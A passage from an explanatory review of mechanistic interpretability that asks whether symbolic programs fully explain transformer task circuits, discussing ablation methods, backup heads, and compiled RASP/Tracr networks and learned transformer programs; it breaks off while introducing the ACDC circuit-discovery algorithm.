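# Whether symbolic programs fully explain the circuits neural networks use for a task

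## What are task circuits and program components?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs. Programmers don't write these algorithms. They emerge as training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to improve its predictions, so researchers have to recover them from the weights. In much of this work on language models, researchers pick a narrow behaviour, such as closing a quotation, and look for the part of the network that produces it. This part is called a task circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one task. A circuit for closing quotations therefore leaves out nearly everything else the model can do. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines circuits as sparse computational subgraphs that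 capture specific aspects of a model's behaviour.

Some circuits look enough like short computer programs that researchers have written the programs out and, in a few cases, run them inside the network in place of the original parts. Such a symbolic program is a set of explicit rules over words and positions that a person can read and run. It may account for everything the network does on the task, or ordinary neural computation alongside it may still perform some or all of the task. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

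### From text to prediction

GPT-2 and current large language models use the transformer design. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a common test subject because it is small. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2), and a stack of layers updates the vectors. A final map then turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

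Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the middle of this process in terms of a residual stream. Each position has a running vector, which at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and whatever earlier layers have added. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The two kinds of component that write to the stream are attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, banks of simple nonlinear units called neurons), which transform the information at a single position. Because every component adds to the same stream, two separate paths can raise the same logit, which is much of the reason it is hard to decide how much a program explains.

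### Where to read and what to copy

An attention head has two jobs. It chooses which earlier tokens to read from, and it copies transformed information from them. For the choice, the head computes a query vector at the current position $i$ and a key vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, takes their dot products as scores, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

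Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. If four tokens have scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0 after the division, the softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the first token gets a weight of about 0.98 and the others get less than 0.01 each. If all four scores were equal, each token would get 0.25.

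The copying uses two other learned matrices, a value map $W_V$ and an output map $W_O$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that how a head chooses tokens is completely separable from what it reads and writes once it has chosen them. In their thought experiment, they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The head's copying half uses the attention pattern $A$ in the same way however it was computed, so a program that outputs a table of the right shape can replace the query-key calculation.

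Because of this separation, what a head copies from "keep" does not depend on which word attends to it. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of the incorrect "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

The two jobs can also stand in for each other. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, pruned a small model down to a circuit that chooses "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens and still got the pronoun right, because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. The copying now did the selecting that the attention pattern had done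 before. A program for the pruned head's attention pattern would be correct but would explain almost nothing, since it could only describe reading every token equally.

### Quote closing

The running example is a task that several research groups have studied. A string opens with a single or a double quotation mark, some text follows, and the model must close it with the same type of mark. After `print("hello` the right continuation is a double mark. For prompts with one open string, the rule takes three lines:

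```
i      = position of the opening quotation mark
kind   = single or double, according to the token at i
answer = closing quotation mark of that kind
```

An attention pattern can carry out only the first line, by putting nearly all its weight on position `i`. For the other two, the network must represent the kind of mark as a quantity the head can copy, then turn the copied quantity into a higher logit for one closing mark than for the other.

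Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found this division of labour in a trained network. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. In their string-closing circuit, the earliest MLP layer produces two signals at the opening token, a quote detector that is positive for both kinds of quote mark and a type classifier that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number, so it attends to whatever the detector has flagged and copies the classifier's sign to the last token. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections.

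A program that finds the opening mark directly from the tokens would make the quote detector redundant, but the type classifier would still be necessary. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports the same effect in a larger model. Somani put programs into two attention heads of a densely trained model the size of GPT-2. When Somani extracted the circuit again, one of the two heads proved unnecessary and dropped out. This left three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the remaining program-driven head, and from that head to the logits. The MLP layer stays in the circuit, even though the program doesn't use it, because it supplies what the head copies.

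Somani altered the model considerably to get a three-connection circuit, and does not claim that the unmodified network contained one. In Somani's usage, a task circuit may be one that a researcher selected purely because it matches the reference rule, which does not establish that the original network worked that way.

### Describing, replacing and building in

A program can bear three different relations to a network, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

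A program can describe a component from outside. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short Python tests for single weights, each returning true at the positions where the weight is supposed to matter. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse network, the test was whether the current token is `import` or `from`. To check a test, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the test returned true and measured whether the model's predictions recovered. They also kept the weight only where the test returned false, which should recover almost nothing. By their strictest count, about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in that network had a test that held up on fresh text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

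The weight itself still does the computing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their tests describe when a weight is active, not what it computes. Most of the tests check one token or its close neighbours, and none tracks a condition such as being inside an open string, partly because the chosen format can hardly express one. The network still closes strings, so readable descriptions of the parts do not necessarily give the rule the circuit follows.

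A program can also replace a component. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, another preprint, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and return an attention matrix. They substituted each function's output for an attention head's own pattern and left the rest of the network running as usual. If the program reads from the wrong tokens, the model's predictions can suffer. Somani does the same with a narrower set of rules (token identities, positions, fixed offsets and Boolean combinations of these), chosen so that an automatic solver can check the result. A successful replacement is good evidence that the program can do the head's job, but weaker evidence that the head was doing it the same way, since different attention patterns can lead to the same answer.

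Finally, a program can exist before the network does, as when researchers write code in RASP, a language designed around transformer operations, and compile it directly into a transformer's weights.

### What is symbolic in a program head

A program head is an attention head whose attention pattern comes from a symbolic program while its value and output maps stay numerical. If $\pi(t)$ is the pattern the program returns for the token sequence $t$, the head computes

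$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \pi(t)_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Only $\pi$, which determines where the head reads, is readable code. In a GPT-2-sized model, with vectors of 768 numbers and twelve heads per layer, each of a head's four matrices has 768 × 64 = 49,152 entries. The program makes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ unnecessary but leaves $W_V$ and $W_O$, which together hold about 98,000 learned numbers. The vectors $x_j$ are also numerical and depend on every layer below the head. A program head for quote closing can therefore read from exactly the right token and still produce the wrong mark if $x_j$ doesn't encode the type of quotation or $W_V$ doesn't extract it.

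### What a full explanation would require

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review an older debate about attention that led to a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on the model. The three-line quote rule is plausible. For it to fully explain how a network closes quotations, the program must give the right answers, the network must depend on the program, the explanation must account for the components left numerical, and there must be no neural route, meaning a path through the learned components that can produce the answer without the program head.

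A circuit's accuracy is meaningful only for a stated set of inputs, or declared domain. Drori pruned a model on sentences that mention two people of opposite gender, where the final pronoun should match the first person. A circuit that picks the opposite of the second person's gender is right on every such sentence. Many pruning runs produced circuits that behaved this way and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

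Testing whether a network depends on a component requires an intervention, usually ablation, which removes the component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. When Gao and colleagues ablated everything except their circuits, performance survived, which makes the circuits sufficient. Performance fell severely when they ablated only the circuits, so the circuits are also necessary. They add that their form of ablation is not a perfect measure of faithfulness. An installed program could pass every check on its answers and still fail an ablation test if nothing later in the network depends on the pattern it computes.

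Redundancy is the reason to ask about neural routes separately. Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot, so testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. A network might also need the program for only some prompts and have a working neural route for the others. The program would then accurately describe one path without fully explaining the network.

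It is less clear what would count as success for the remaining components, which are numerical. Elhage and colleagues reduced each of their one-layer models to tables of how tokens affect one another. They said they understood the models in the way one understands a huge linear regression. No algorithmic mystery remained, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table had some 2.5 billion entries, too many to hold in one's head. The numerical part of Gao and colleagues' string circuit is small enough to put into words, since the copied signal is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. A dense program head has no description that short. Somani checks in exact arithmetic that the remaining numbers lead to the right mark on every prompt in a fixed list. This establishes what the numbers do on those prompts but does not give a rule for how they do it.

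## How does removing a head separate a program from a neural route?

If a network still closes quotations correctly after a researcher removes its program head, some neural route must be producing the answer. If it starts getting them wrong, the answer depended at least partly on the head. But the result can change with what the researcher substitutes for the head's output and how much of the rest of the network is running.

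### What goes in the head's place

Removing a head means replacing the output that later layers receive from it. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with the head's output on another input, called the donor.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in models trained for mathematical reasoning, write the output of head $h$ at position $t$ on input $x$ as a sum:

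$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$$

A head's output can be written as $\mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is its average over prompts and $\delta$ is whatever varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, mean ablation removes only $\delta$, and resampling replaces $\delta$ with the value from a donor prompt.

Suppose a quote-closing head writes 5 after a double opening mark and 3 after a single one. Later layers treat anything above 4 as double and anything below 4 as single, and no other route carries this information. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0, which later layers treat as a very strong single mark. Single-quoted strings still close correctly but double-quoted ones fail, so accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. Mean ablation with a balanced reference set gives exactly 4, which favours neither mark. But if 90% of the reference strings use double marks,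 the mean is 4.8, and later layers treat every mark as double. On a test set with the same proportions, the network is still right 90% of the time, so the head looks almost unnecessary. Resampling the head's output from strings with the opposite mark makes every answer wrong. Removing the same head therefore lowers accuracy by 10, 50 or 100 percentage points, depending on the replacement and the test set.

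*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all of these replacements on one scale. It pairs each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, 0 puts it at the midpoint between the two prompts' values, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the example above, zero ablation is a dose of −4 on double-quoted prompts and +4 on single-quoted ones. It therefore pushes the component far past the partner's value on half the prompts and strengthens the correct signal on the other half.

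Park and colleagues compared "reasoning heads", which appear in a model's circuit only after it has learned from a stronger reasoning model, with heads that appear only in the original model's circuit. In a pilot on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), mean ablation of five heads from either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so it barely distinguished the groups. Park and colleagues attribute this to the reference set, because open-ended mathematics prompts differ so much in length and stage of reasoning that an average at a given position resembles none of them.

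Park and colleagues switched to zero ablation, which separated the groups, though not consistently. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, removing the reasoning heads mattered more. It lowered the score from 30.0 to 26.6, or about one of the exam's 30 problems, while removing the original model's heads left the score unchanged. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on that exam from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely, which seems about right.

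The choice of replacement values can matter less on narrow tasks. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) used short templated prompts that continue a sequence such as "1 2 3". The most important components stayed mostly the same whether the replacement values came from random, repeated or reordered sequences. Quote closing on a declared domain is closer to this case, because a researcher can list the prompts, balance the two kinds of quotation mark and match positions.

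### Four measurements

A researcher needs two tests to separate a program from a neural route. The full-model test measures the full model's accuracy with and without the program head, and the circuit-only test does the same for the circuit alone.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) uses mean ablation to test whether a whole circuit that completes syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium is necessary and sufficient. The sufficiency test ablates only the attention heads outside the circuit, so every MLP layer keeps running. A test like this is meant to run the circuit alone, but it also runs a lot of computation that nobody has listed as part of the circuit, and a neural route could pass through that computation.

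The table covers one prompt at a time.

| Full model | Full model without program head | Circuit alone | Circuit without program head | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | The circuit itself contains a neural route. |
| right | right | right | wrong | The circuit depends on the program head, but the full model has a neural route that the circuit leaves out. |
| right | wrong | right | wrong | No neural route gives the answer by itself. The program head may still need neural components to work with. |
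| right | wrong | right | right | The circuit contains a neural route, but other parts of the full model interfere with it once the head is gone. |
| right | right | wrong | either | The circuit is incomplete, and the full model has a neural route. |
| right | wrong | wrong | either | The circuit is incomplete, and the full model needs the program head. |
| wrong | either | either | either | The model fails on this prompt, so there is no successful behaviour to explain. |

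Each prompt should be scored separately because an average can mix several rows. Quote closing has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. If removing the program head lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, the network might have a working neural route for half the prompts and be guessing on the rest. A weak neural route that does better than chance on every prompt could give the same figure. Correct answers can also be lucky. A network that always prints a double mark gets every double-quoted prompt right without any route that reads the opening token, so the test set needs matched prompts with each kind of mark.

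### Two routes joined by OR or by AND

A toy network shows what removing one component at a time can miss. Take a prompt that opens with a single mark, and let the margin $m$ be the logit for a single closing mark minus the logit for a double one. The network is right when $m$ is above zero. A program head adds $p = 2$ to the margin, a neural head adds $n = 2$, and the rest of the network leans towards a double mark by an amount $b$:

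$$m = p + n - b$$

If $b$ is 1, either the program head or the neural head can overcome the lean by itself, but if $b$ is 3, the network needs both. The rest of the network is the same in both cases.

| Zero-ablated | Margin with OR ($b=1$) | Margin with AND ($b=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3, right | 1, right |
| program head | 1, right | −1, wrong |
| neural head | 1, right | −1, wrong |
| both heads | −1, wrong | −3, wrong |

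In the OR network, removing either head alone leaves the answer right, which is the redundancy that Kadem and Zheng warn about. Only removing both shows that the network needs at least one of them. In the AND network, removing either head makes the answer wrong. If only the program head were removed, the network would fail completely, which would correctly show that the program takes part but not that the neural head contributes equally.

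The OR network also causes problems for methods that find circuits by pruning, where a researcher removes components one by one as long as the answer stays right. If the researcher tests the neural head first, it is removed, and the program head then has to stay. If the program head is tested first, the reverse happens. The surviving head will look necessary in the circuit-only test because pruning has already removed the other one. When the program head survives, the result matches the second row of the table of outcomes, where the program head is necessary in the circuit but not in the full model.

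Measuring the margin instead of the answer helps in this example, because removing one head of the OR network lowers the margin from 3 to 1. It doesn't help if the neural head writes only when the program head's signal is missing. The margin is then $\max(p, n) - b$. With $b = 1$, removing either head alone leaves the margin at 1, and removing both lowers it to −1.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this is a general limitation. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from these can tell them apart. Their remedy is to remove the known component or set of components $S$ first, and then to ask how much more each remaining component $u$ matters:

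$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Removing $u$ while $S$ stays changes the logits by $\delta z_u$, and removing $u$ after $S$ changes them by a further $\delta z_{u|S}$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. In the toy network with a dormant backup, removing the neural head changes the margin by 0 when the program head is present and by 2 when the program head is absent.

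The method suits program heads because the researcher already knows which component to remove first. It also takes few evaluations. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. With a known set of three heads, Gong and colleagues need only 284 evaluations, two for each of the other 141 heads plus two shared ones. A single pass would still miss a backup that becomes active only after a second backup is also removed.

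### The same head on numerals and number words

Lan and colleagues' sequence-continuation study shows how much the results of full-model and circuit-only tests can differ in a trained network. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts with a sequence of numerals ("2, 3, 4"), number words or months mixed in among other words, and measured the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item in the prompt's sequence. For each task, they pruned the network to a circuit that kept at least 80% of this difference, then removed individual heads from both the circuit and the full model.

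The figures give the percentage loss in logit difference, which is not a loss in accuracy. Head 0.1 is head 1 in layer 0.

| Head removed | Numerals, full model | Numerals, circuit only | Number words, full model | Number words, circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.60 | 44.29 | 91.90 | 78.74 |
| 4.4 | 13.10 | 33.19 | 52.08 | 34.11 |
| 7.11 | 47.21 | 41.64 | 61.51 | 44.78 |
| 9.1 | 8.78 | 34.94 | 29.93 | 27.74 |

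Removing head 0.1 from the full model lowers performance by 4.60% on numerals and 91.90% on number words. When only the numerals circuit is run, removing the same head lowers performance by 44.29%. A researcher who tested only numerals in the full model would call the head unimportant.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned backup paths for numerals that take over when head 0.1 is removed, or that head 0.1 may itself be a backup that matters only after pruning has removed other components. Both explanations are versions of OR, and the published losses don't distinguish between them. One way to find out would be to remove head 0.1 from the full model and search for heads that become more important.

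The 91.90% loss from removing head 0.1 shows that the model depends on it for number words, but not that the head computes which number comes next. Lan and colleagues think the head probably recognises repeated tokens in general, which are common in their templated prompts ("born in … born in …"), and isn't specific to sequences. A program describing the head would therefore detect repetition and leave the counting unexplained. Lan and colleagues find that much of the counting happens in the MLP of layer 9.

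Their results also show that a circuit can outperform the model it came from. When they ran the months task on the circuit they had found for numerals, the logit difference was 113.52% of the full model's. They suggest that some of the ablated heads normally inhibit the answer. This interference could produce the odd result that the circuit still works without its program head but the full model does not.

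### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers had found backup paths before. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, the task of continuing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the last position. In Gong and colleagues' figures, removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup name-mover heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

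McGrath and colleagues named this behaviour the Hydra effect in 2023. It is also known as self-repair, although the network's weights stay fixed. Later components produce different outputs because they receive different inputs. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that the repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. Some of it came from late-layer neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. Some came from the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer.

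Gong and colleagues' 2026 method makes the backups easier to find. It ranks the eight known backup heads well above most others, scoring 0.941 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best competing method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The ranking still has false candidates near the top (average precision 0.557), but the heads it selects do perform the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the selected heads at their normal outputs, the margin dropped sharply.

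The backups also respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, not just to damage in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers, and kept the 16 closest matches. Removing these sets gave a ranking score of only 0.40 for the known backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model. Its controls disturb the network by the same amount and at the same place as an ablation, but are unrelated to what the missing block computed. Compensation depends on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance. A sensible control for removing a program head would therefore be to remove other heads whose loss does comparable damage.

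Ahmad and colleagues disagree about what the backups are doing. In their account nothing wakes up. Certain components push against an important signal all the time, and they stop pushing when the signal goes. They call such a component a counterweight, and describe its contribution to the answer as a straight line in the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is a fixed property of component $r$. If it is negative, the component's support for the answer grows as the original signal shrinks. Support from a component that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat for a while and then rise.

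They tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 downstream components these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all as counterweights. The evidence covers doses between −1 and +1, and the response levels off beyond full inversion. Zero ablation can fall well outside that range, as it did in the quote-closing example.

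The meaning of a small ablation effect depends on whether backups become active or reduce their opposition when a head is removed. Suppose a program head adds 4 to the margin and a counterweight always subtracts half of what the head adds, leaving a normal margin of 2. Removing the head lowers the margin to 0, so the network can only guess. The measured effect is 2, half of what the head writes, yet no second route exists. A researcher who inferred a neural route from the difference between those two numbers would be wrong, but could avoid the mistake by checking whether the network still gave the right answer. Freezing the responding component, as Gong and colleagues did, can't distinguish the two explanations, because holding a counterweight at its normal opposing value would also lower the margin. Turning the program head down gradually would be more informative.

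If the full model still works without the head, a neural route can produce the answer, but that route may not have been producing it before the removal. It could be a dormant backup that does nothing while the program head is running. The program could then account for the answer in normal operation, even though the network can also produce it without the program.

### Training a network to have fewer backups

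Another response is to build a network in which removals are easier to read. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, changes both the architecture and the training objective. The network keeps the original token embeddings in a frozen stream and accumulates context in a separate one, which limits where backup computation can go. Each head also has a learned gate that can turn it down. The main change is that every layer has to predict the next token, not just the last. The training loss adds a weighted penalty for each earlier layer's errors:

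$$L = L_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell} w_\ell L_\ell$$

The weights $w_\ell$ grow with depth. Kerce hypothesizes that ordinary training lets layers leave decisions to later layers and duplicate one another's work, while a layer trained to make its own prediction will make a more distinct contribution. The control network has the same architecture and training data, but only its last layer is trained to predict.

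Kerce zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer of each network. On a test of whether the model preserves capital letters, this lowered performance by 11.4% in the layer-supervised network and 2.1% in the control. On pronoun gender, the losses were 2.0% and 0.3%. On Winograd schemas, sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes some knowledge of the world, removal slightly improved both networks, by 1.15% and 0.05%. Kerce describes the effects as 5 to 23 times larger in the layer-supervised network.

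The evidence for such a large ratio is weak. The three tests have 8, 16 and 50 cases. The factor of 23 comes from dividing by an effect close to zero, and the 95% interval for the supervised network's Winograd result includes zero (−0.38% to 3.12%). The paper's capitalisation figures are also inconsistent. Its results table lists the losses as 11.4% and 2.1%, but its heatmap shows 2.7% and 0.7% for what appear to be the same removals.

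The spread across individual Winograd sentences is more persuasive. The standard deviation is 6.32% in the supervised network and 0.63% in the control, so some sentences depend on the removed heads far more than the average suggests. Kerce takes this as a sign that the supervised network has fewer hidden backups, but it could also mean that the network is more fragile. The heatmap gives some support to Kerce's reading, since the heads that matter for capital letters barely affect pronoun gender.

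These networks have six layers of six heads and were trained on grade-school instructional text. Even the control has the frozen stream and the gates. Kerce does not claim that the method works on large models. If it did, removing a head would measure its contribution more directly, but only in a network trained to have fewer backups. The result would not show how many backups an ordinary network has.

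## What do networks built from known programs show?

A researcher who compiles a program into a network's weights can predict what each ablation should do. If the result differs, the test is at fault, because the program is the whole mechanism.

### From RASP to weights

Most of this work starts from RASP, the language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program operates on whole sequences, such as `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, counted from 0). Elementwise operations change each item separately, as an MLP layer does. A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head.

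`select` compares every key with every query and returns a table with a 1 wherever a condition holds. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 0, 2 and the condition "key is less than query", the table is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

`aggregate` averages the values that each row selects. Given the values 10, 20 and 30, it returns 10, 0 and 15, since the third row selects the first two values and the second row selects nothing. The quote rule, for prompts with one open string, needs one elementwise step and one such pair:

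```
is_quote = tokens is a single or double quotation mark
opening  = select(is_quote, true, ==)
kind     = aggregate(opening, tokens)
```

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into an MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. The `select` step fixes a head's query and key matrices, and the `aggregate` step fixes its value and output matrices. A compiled head therefore has no learned part to explain, unlike the program heads Somani installed, which keep their learned value and output maps. Shaw and colleagues have since released ALTA, an alternative language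 with its own compiler.

### Removing heads from a compiled sorter

One of Lindner and colleagues' examples sorts a list of numbers without duplicates:

```
lower  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target = selector_width(lower)
match  = select(target, indices, ==)
sorted = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The compiled network has two working heads. For each token, the first head attends to the smaller tokens, and `selector_width` counts them. Attention can only average, so the head also attends to a start-of-sequence marker, copying a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. If there are $n$ smaller tokens, the average is $1/(1+n)$, which the next MLP layer converts to $n$. On the input 3, 1, 2, the head outputs 1/3, 1 and 1/2, and the MLP layer turns these into the target positions 2, 0 and 1. At each position, the second head attends to the token whose target is that position and copies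 it, which gives 1, 2, 3.

The program predicts the effect of removing either head. The donor input for resampling here is 4, 5, 6.

| Intervention on the input 3, 1, 2 | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 |
| zero the first head | unsorted, because all three tokens get the same target position |
| resample the first head | 3, 1, 2, because the donor's targets are 0, 1, 2 |
| zero the second head | the same token at every position, whatever the input |
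| resample the second head | 4, 5, 6 |

The original tokens remain in the residual stream, but the output map reads only from the dimensions reserved for `sorted`, and only the second head writes there, so no path to the output bypasses either head. The full-model and circuit-only tests must also agree, since nothing outside the circuit affects the output. Resampling is the stricter test because the program has to predict which wrong answer the network will give, as well as that it will fail.

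### Training a network that ends up as a program

Tracr compiles a program that someone has already written. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained networks under constraints that let them convert the trained networks into Python. Every variable has its own dimensions, as in Tracr. Each attention head learns to use one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and learns a table that maps each query value to one key value. The head attends to the nearest token whose key matches, or to the first token if none does. Some heads count matches instead of copying from one. Each MLP layer consists of lookup tables with two inputs.

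Gradient descent can't directly train discrete choices like these, so each choice starts as a weighted mixture of the options. During training, a temperature setting falls from 3.0 to 0.01, which concentrates the weight on one option. Friedman and colleagues then keep the option with the most weight for each choice and convert the network to code. The code computes the same function as the discrete network.

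They tested the method on seven small algorithmic tasks, with sequences of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated these tasks, added an addition task, and also measured how often the complete answer was right. The figures are percentages for the best models.

| Task | Tokens right, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens right, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers right, Lee and colleagues |
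|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Add two numbers | not tested | 75.12 | 2.73 |

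The constraints hurt performance more as the tasks grow. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum input length and the vocabulary size to 16, the constrained networks fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in the hardest setting. The constrained networks did better on real text. For finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the constrained network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. On four text-classification datasets, the two were within about three points of each other.

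Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the training procedure, because they could write correct programs by hand that training didn't find. For example, a network with two layers of one head each can reverse a sequence, but with random starting weights it reached about 24% accuracy on the larger version of that task. When they set its attention choices and the MLP layer's input variables to the known solution and trained the rest, it reached 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. Accuracy was still 94% to 95% when they left only the MLP layer's input variables random, but about 20% or lower when they left only the second head's choice of variables random.

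Making the choices discrete can also destroy a solution that training has found. Partway through one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the soft network got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from the same checkpoint matched the correct digits only 14.16% of the time. The soft network was computing with mixtures that no single choice reproduced. The program is therefore a poor account of the soft network, even though it fully describes the discrete one.

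Even a complete program may be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues' best program for checking one type of bracket ran to 9,975 lines, or 892 after automatic pruning. The final classifier, which turns the program's variables into an answer, also keeps its learned numerical weights. Lee and colleagues traced an error to these weights in a program that ranks tokens by frequency. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. One head's code correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the classifier scored 3 slightly above 4 for second place (15.894 to 15.797). The weights on the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, putting 4 in second place. Lee and colleagues explained individual errors like this one, but they didn't recover the whole ranking algorithm from more than 2,000 lines of code.

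A perfect test score was also misleading. One program that counted occurrences got every sampled test answer right, but an automatic solver found that it returned 6 for an input of seven 4s. Its attention head counted seven correctly, but the training data never contained the answer 7, so the classifier had no label for it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. The five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens, a declared domain small enough to check exhaustively instead of by sampling.

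### Recovering circuits that are already known

Known programs can also be used to test algorithms that search for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced one such algorithm, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backward from the output, replacing the signal on each connection with the signal from another input. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

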